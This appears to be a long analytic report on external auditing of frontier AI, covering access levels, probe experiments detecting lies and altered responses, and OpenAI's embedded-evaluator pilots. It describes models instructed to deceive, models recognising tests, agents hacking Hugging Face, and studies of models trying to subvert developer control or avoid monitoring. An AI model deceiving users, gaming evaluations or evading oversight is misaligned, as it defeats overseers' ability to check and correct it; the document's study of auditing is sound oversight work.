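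*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests have the practical advantage of working on any model, however its developer built it. An auditor can put the same questions to five competing chatbots, but a method that relies on one model's internal values may need a lot of work before it works on another.

### Three levels of access

Companies and evaluators also lacked a common way to describe access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. The paper then combines these into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

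| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training | Word probabilities, further training on the evaluator's own data | All internal values, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, how the safeguards work | How the developer ran its own tests | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data |
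| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the result |

Level 1 counts as black-box access, but it is much more than an academic gets by paying for an API. Ordinary customers can't query a version without safety training, and they rarely learn how the safeguards work.

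Charnock and colleagues intend the levels to clarify the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). As they read it, companies that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match their three levels to these standards. The matching is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The European Commission says the relevant chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

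The Code is more specific about time. Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The paper is inconsistent about how much time evaluators get at Level 1. The text says they have too little time to design their own tests, but the table lists the full 20 days.

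The paper also gives mixed answers on whether one kind of access can replace another. It says they don't appear to be interchangeable, because a backdoor would be very hard to find with questions alone, even if the evaluator had all the training data. But it also says word probabilities could partly make up for a short deadline. Suppose a model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 80%. An evaluator who can see that number learns it from one query. If she couldn't see it, she could ask the question 100 times and count the answers, but her estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

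### A small network in place of an auditor

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure trades of this kind. They couldn't hire thousands of auditors and give each one different resources, so they trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to do the auditor's job. Their method has five main steps:

1. Choose something to audit and a way to score the result.
2. Train a probe on examples for which the researchers know the right answer.
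3. Test the probe on examples it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this with different amounts of access, data and computing.
5. Draw curves through the combinations that give equally good results.

*Access* means how much of the model the probe can read. A neural network is made of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the model's output. Higher levels add the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, then the hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output. *Data* means the number of queries or answers available to the probe. *Computing* means the size of the probe, measured by how many numbers it can adjust during training.

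Each curve joins combinations of access and queries that produce equally good audits, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. If an auditor with little access and many queries is on the same curve as one with more access and fewer queries, the extra queries have made up for the missing access. A company that refused to show its model's internals could then offer free queries instead. If extra queries never take the auditor to a better curve, that offer would not improve the audit.

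### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe had to estimate a model's *fairness gap*, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends whether to approve a claim, and it approves 60% of claims from one group and 50% from another. The gap is 10 percentage points. If an auditor tests 50 claims from each group, the standard error of her estimate is

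√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.099,

or about 10 points, as large as the gap itself. With 1,000 claims from each group, it falls to 2.2 points.

A small test can also make fair software look unfair, because the gap counts as positive whichever group has the higher approval rate. If the true approval rate is 50% for both groups, the measured gap will average about 8 points in tests with 50 claims per group.

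Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data and deliberately widened the gap in some and narrowed it in others. The probes used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate, half from each group. The table shows how much each resource reduced the average error.

| Resource | Reduction in error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More queries, with a probe of at least moderate size | 4 to 10 |
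| A larger probe | 2 to 10 |
| Deeper access | 1 to 3 |

Access to the model's internals matters so little here because the gap in approval rates is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. A company that limits her to 100 queries would help her more by allowing more queries than by showing her the model's hidden layers.

The result for computing is less convincing. A human auditor would subtract one average from the other, which takes hardly any computing. The probe had to learn from examples how to estimate the gap, and with 100 queries it received 5,450 numbers at once. The smallest probes could fit only one neuron in each layer, so it isn't surprising that larger ones did better.

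A fairness gap doesn't prove discrimination by itself, because one group may have more valid claims than the other. An auditor would also need to compare how often the software is wrong for each group.

### Catching altered responses

The second task was to detect a developer who cheats. The auditor asks what the model predicts for one person, and the developer reports the model's prediction for someone else. To make this hard to notice, Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute who was as similar as possible to the first person, but for whom the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers, again trained on invented data.

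They scored the probes by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen altered response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two altered responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The altered response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

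Probes that saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, then the middle layer by almost nothing and the first by 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains information about the person that later layers have lost. Even with all of this access, the average was only about 0.69, but it includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than guessing at any level of access. Going beyond about 100 queries per model hardly helped.

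How hard the cheating is to detect depends on how carefully the developer does it. When the researchers chose substitutes by taking the most similar person with the opposite prediction and ignoring confidence, the model's confidence in its predictions for them was very low, and the raw score was enough to detect almost all of them.

A real auditor could also use methods that weren't available to the probes. If the product is public, she could send the same query from an ordinary account and compare the two responses. This would work as long as the company didn't recognise her. If she had the weights, she could run the model herself. Access to hidden layers is most useful to an auditor who can do neither, such as one testing an unreleased model through a connection the company controls. The company could fake the internal values too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than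 changing an answer.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, the researchers used four language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from an existing collection called Liars' Bench. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and the model has hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was following an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the instructions.

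The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers of its own, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

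In the full results, probes given only text needed 3,000 transcripts to reach 0.86. If they had also been given word probabilities, they would have needed roughly 800, so showing an auditor these probabilities would reduce the number of transcripts needed by about 2,200.

Hidden layers look harder to replace with more transcripts. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Goyal and colleagues conclude that, on average, more data doesn't make up for missing access. But the results for each model show that this conclusion depends heavily on Qwen.

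| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

Without Qwen, the averages are 0.910 and 0.905, with the extra transcripts slightly ahead. An auditor can't know in advance whether a new model will behave like Qwen or like Mistral. The transcripts covered only about 450 statements per model, so the larger samples mostly repeated the same statements with different wording. A more varied set might have helped more.

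Most of the warnings from a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still be false when lies are rare. If the suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, the detector can catch about 93% of lies while wrongly flagging 7% of honest replies. About half of the replies in the experiment were lies. If a chatbot lies in 1% of replies, then out of 10,000 replies the detector will flag 93 of the 100 lies and 693 honest replies, so only 12% of its warnings will be right.

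The bigger problem is that the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies were of three kinds:

- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question.
- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it normally gives.
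- The model describes itself as the opposite of how it usually does, for example as selfish instead of supportive.

On multiple-choice lies, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing, but 0.74 for Qwen. For probes with hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028. Larger probes did slightly better.

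Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. The probes were not given the instruction directly, but it was in the model's prompt when the model produced the hidden values. If so, some of the apparent advantage of hidden layers comes from how the researchers produced the lies. If a company instructed its benefits chatbot to deny that a certain grant exists, a probe might detect that, but reading the system prompt would be quicker and more reliable. The probes' low scores on new kinds of lie are a better guide to how they would perform in the harder case, where a model deceives people without being instructed to.

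### How far the results apply

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input, so they are a poor stand-in for a chatbot. The language models are much more realistic, but they are older and less capable than today's leading models, and the researchers tested them on only one task. The results for fairness and altered responses may not hold for much larger models.

The probes also represent only one kind of auditor, one that can't ask a follow-up question after a suspicious answer, read the company's documents or train the model further. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound, because another method might do better with the same resources. But their charts overstate the scores by showing the best of 64 runs, chosen by test score, which no auditor could know in advance. For example, modestly sized probes given only Mistral's replies averaged 0.777, but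 the chart shows 0.806.

The most access the experiment tested was reading the model's internal values. This didn't include access to the weights, so the experiment didn't test the attacks and further training that much of the 2024 argument depends on. It therefore doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues. Its results for altered responses and familiar lies support their argument, while its fairness result shows that some audits need little more than the ability to ask the model enough questions.

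The experiment also shows a drawback of fixed access levels. Charnock and colleagues' scheme provides word probabilities at Level 2 but full access to the hidden layers only at Level 3, together with everything else inside the model. The largest gain in lie detection came from a single hidden layer, which a company could offer without the rest. Goyal and colleagues sensibly recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing each kind of audit needs.

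### What deeper access puts at risk

Companies have reasons to refuse access to even one layer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, rates the risks based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The table gives some of the ratings.

| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round its safeguards |
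|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and see outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Read internal values and weights | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Change the model, including by further training | Medium | High | High |

Even access limited to asking questions carries a risk of theft, because a competitor can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access, because an outsider could insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. This is a problem for the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, which allows further training at Level 2 but full access to internal values only at Level 3. An auditor who only wants to look for signs of lying doesn't need to change the model.

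These ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google supported the project. The ratings also use the same row for reading a hidden layer and reading the weights, although the two reveal very different amounts. In the lie detection task, the researchers averaged each hidden layer over the whole reply and reduced it to 256 numbers. A company could do that calculation on its own computers and give the auditor only the result.

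That would reduce the risk but not remove it. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and internal values could let someone reconstruct the weights. So a company would need to check which numbers an auditor was requesting, and how many.

At least one model has clearly leaked after a company gave outsiders access. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had given the researchers the weights, which an audit doesn't require. Most of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues list don't involve evaluators. One is the indictment of a former Google employee on charges of stealing trade secrets about the company's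 AI data centres. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

The proposed safeguards fall into three groups:

- **Technical:** the model stays on the company's servers, the auditor runs her tests through a special API, and her account expires automatically.
- **Physical:** the auditor works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors, checks nuclear sites in person.
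- **Legal:** contracts forbid disclosure and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

These measures require money and staff time, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge may be scarce just before a release. Some could also weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which would help catch a thief but would also show the company the test questions, and it could then train its next model on them. The EU avoids this problem for its own evaluations by letting the Commission demand that a provider turn logging off, but a private auditor has no such power.

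Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which the auditor develops her tests on a mock version of the model and data and submits them to run on the real ones. The weights never leave the company, and the auditor can still use methods that need access to the model's internals. But if the company runs the tests, she has to trust it not to substitute another model or misreport the results. The probes in the second task could not detect this kind of cheating from outputs alone.

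## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to some of its internal resources. Such an evaluator could run tests on the company's systems herself instead of relying on the company to run them honestly. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Less than three weeks later, one of the four complained publicly that OpenAI was giving it too little access.

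### From the pledges to the agreements

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Anthropic later promised to give independent evaluators the same level of access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares this promise with what followed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedding evaluators as the first step in a wider call by company leaders to pace the development of the most advanced models.

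Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It cites posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and by Elon Musk, and asks every company at the frontier of AI to meet at least five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns them, has other significant business with them or pays them according to their findings.
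2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
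4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues if they reach some.
5. Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to staff candidly, one to one.

The signatories included Joy Buolamwini, Arvind Narayanan and Stephen Casper, as well as Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the non-profit research lab Transluce.

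OpenAI's first announcements were vague by comparison. On 22 September it said outside groups could assess its models during training, not just before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The same day, it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is normal for a security flaw, which attackers could use. It is less helpful for a finding about how often a model misbehaves, because the company may have replaced the version tested by the time the finding is published.

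OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, involves four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic's follow-up has been less closely tied to its pledge. On 5 November METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development, which NPR says prompted concern in the field. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model until January to improve security and alignment.

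### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final *checkpoint*, the saved state of a model that the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

A company may use a model internally long before anyone outside the company can. If the model causes harm during that period, a test just before release comes too late. Apollo cites the Hugging Face incident as an example, since the problem arose much earlier in development.

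Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. For example, a company's software might monitor AI agents for misbehaviour in only four of the five teams that use them. A tester could question the model for a month without discovering this gap, but an evaluator with access to the company's records might find it quickly.

The third reason is that models increasingly recognise tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra. An embedded evaluator can avoid much of this problem by reading records of ordinary internal work, which nobody designed as a test.

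These are good arguments about dangers that arise before release, and Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests that deeper access can help with some audits. The arguments are weaker as a general case for embedding. For example, a researcher can find out how often a chatbot gives claimants the wrong savings limit with the public product and a good answer key, without working inside OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI

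METR had already tried something similar on a small scale in its outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises to address seven agreed questions, and covered events from 26 June to 13 July.

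Near the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers still can't see the redacted material, but they learn whether the people who saw it think it matters.

The table compares the inquiry with the two November agreements that the evaluators have described most fully.

| | METR's inquiry | Apollo's pilot | Transluce's pilot |
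|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Staff | Three researchers | Six | People whom OpenAI has approved |
| Subject | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in one incident | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
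| What OpenAI can ask to redact | The report notes any further redactions that affected its conclusions | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | One report | Two reports | One report, on released models only |

The pilots allow far more work. Three people can put in at most 18 days of labour over six days, and six people can put in 510 over four months, or about 85 working days. But METR's team had one incident to explain, while Apollo has to look for something that may never have happened.

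### What the evaluators can see and ask

OpenAI gives each evaluator a different selection of materials. In its announcement, OpenAI said evaluators will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Apollo is to receive selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints from training, some of the training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. It can also talk to researchers who know the background. It will use all this to assess four claims:

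- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to try.
- They have not tried during OpenAI's internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

This format has the advantage that a single clear counterexample can refute a claim. Confirming a claim is much harder, because three of the four claims are that something doesn't happen.

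According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw written reasoning, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, and selected internal evaluations, and they can run some of their own tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

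METR perhaps has the most freedom to choose its questions, though only within a training run that OpenAI chose. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and it may find failures that OpenAI's own checks missed.

Goodfire, which analyses the numbers inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which is fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent evaluation.

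### What the evaluators can publish

Transluce and Apollo both control what their reports conclude, but OpenAI reads the reports first and can ask for redactions.

Apollo's rule against redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable is useful but hard to enforce, since a company that dislikes a finding can usually call the evidence for it confidential. Suppose Apollo found that a model had tried to avoid monitoring in 12 of 4,000 internal tasks. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the transcripts, because they contain unreleased code, and the total of 4,000, because it reveals how much the company uses the model. Readers would then learn that the model had misbehaved, but not how often or how badly. Apollo has the right to explain how such redactions affect its conclusions, which probably protects readers more than the rule does.

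Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it tests three released models that deceive users in 2%, 3% and 3% of trials, and an internal model that does so in 20%. The highest rate it could publish would be 3%. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. The committee has authority over the company and would know about the internal model's results, but the public would not, even though it should under the letter's third condition.

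Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule is sensible because employees can be wrong about work they know only from a colleague, but it is least helpful when a company wants to deny the information. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

NPR also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

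OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about what they learn informally. This would be enough for most technical questions, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to describe a problem without her managers knowing that she raised it.

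In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI abruptly dismissed all three of them from its safety staff, and that former colleagues have become afraid to work openly with outside organisations. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, and it doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for helping METR. But the fear could limit what evaluators learn even if it is unfounded.

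### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks into the pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and accused Meinke of trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

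If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo has the stronger case, because OpenAI promised models and checkpoints, in the plural, for the first stage alone when it announced the pilot. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access might follow, but a four-month pilot leaves little time for that. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess Apollo's four claims.

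A rough calculation shows why Nightingale's second point matters. Suppose there is an even chance that training encouraged subversion somewhere, and that any such fault lies in one of ten equal parts of the training. An evaluator examines one part, would certainly spot a fault there, and finds nothing. The chance that a fault exists has fallen from 50% to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 47%.

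So readers would learn almost nothing from a clean report. If the evaluator had examined all ten parts and could spot a fault nine times out of ten, a clean report would have lowered the chance of a fault to 9% (0.05 / 0.55). A report of a fault would be valuable in either case.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended settling access rights before a review begins, and the dispute shows what can happen when they aren't settled. Before signing, Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Steinhardt signed the letter asking for the access of senior employees, but eight weeks later his organisation accepted terms that it says are not comparable to "employee-level" access. Both organisations seem to have decided that limited access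 was better than none. That may be right, but it also means that OpenAI could offer less than the letter's minimum and still attract two of the best-known evaluators in the field.

### Whether insiders can stay independent

The broadcasters who tested AI assistants could report significant issues in 76% of Gemini's responses without Google's permission. An evaluator embedded in a company gives up some of that freedom to see evidence that would otherwise be unavailable, so the case for embedding depends on how much freedom the evaluator loses.

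Money is the easiest problem to fix. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce therefore can't lose a fee by writing a harsh report, but it could still lose access, because the two sides have not finalised the details of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften the first report, even if nobody asks her to.

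Conflicts of interest arising from researchers' careers are harder to manage. Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning there. Nothing suggests that either was a lenient evaluator, and people who have done both jobs probably do each of them better. But the field is small, and a researcher who spends four months working with OpenAI's staff may want to impress them in the hope of being hired. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. AI companies can also try to buy whole organisations. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a possible sale on that scale would create a much larger conflict than most consultancy fees.

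The company can also benefit from hosting evaluators, whatever they find. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight by arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and that companies can keep AI safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. More credible evaluators make this argument more persuasive, and the company can use it as soon as it announces their involvement, before they have reported any findings.

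Apollo Research's response to these worries is "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Meinke's complaint is some evidence that this works, because an evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement would have had to stay silent until the final report, or permanently.

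Using several evaluators should also help, as the letter's second condition suggests. If each has a 70% chance of finding a certain fault, two working independently have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of finding it between them. OpenAI has four organisations but has given them mostly different questions, so many faults have only one chance of being found. Evaluators who all depend on the same selection of documents would also tend to miss the same things.

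Embedding evaluators looks better suited to finding faults than to certifying that there are none. If Apollo or METR reports a serious fault even though OpenAI chose the materials and read the draft, readers have good reason to believe it. They have much less reason to trust a clean report, at least until the evaluators can choose what to examine.

### Standards, levels of assurance and the White House deadline

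The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, so OpenAI was not quite right to say that there are no standards. In its letter, the forum cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that companies and evaluators should adopt more widely. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, which should make the result easier to compare with other evaluations. Transluce also published its terms on staff selection and pay before starting work. All seven outside reports that Staufer and colleagues scored lacked these details.

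*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and consider risks across the whole company. At the top level, auditors check continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

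These assurance levels describe how far anyone can rely on the conclusion, while the levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what a company gives an evaluator. METR's six-day inquiry and the November pilots all seem closer to the first assurance level than the second, because each covers a limited period and depends on materials that OpenAI agreed to show.

Outside auditors may soon become more common. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. The same plan sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on companies' internal controls, so auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

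Promising to hire an auditor is also weaker than promising to admit an embedded evaluator with an employee's access. A company could keep the first promise by paying an accountancy firm to check that its safety team exists and follows its own procedures. Such audits would still be useful, and they would cover companies that have announced no embedded evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

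### What the first phase leaves out

OpenAI says the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". None of the four measures how often ChatGPT is right, whether it gives the same answer a week later, or how it affects the people who rely on it.

Transluce comes closest, because it will study whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, and it can publish its results on released models. But even a good test for manipulation doesn't show how many users a model has manipulated.

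This is a reasonable place to start if the greatest danger is a model that escapes its developer's control, and outsiders have no other way to study models before release. But it leaves some of the most valuable evidence inside the company unused. An embedded social scientist could examine the results of OpenAI's own experiments on users, or check the classifiers behind its published figures on how people use ChatGPT. An evaluator studying the benefits chatbot could see whether people who ask about a claim come back with the same problem a week later.

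Even the forum's conditions wouldn't guarantee studies of societal effects, because they bar evaluators from seeing customers' sensitive data. This protects users, but such studies would need a workaround, such as giving evaluators only totals. The letter describes embedding evaluators as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, most of whom will never have an agreement with OpenAI and still lack firm protection when they test its products from outside.
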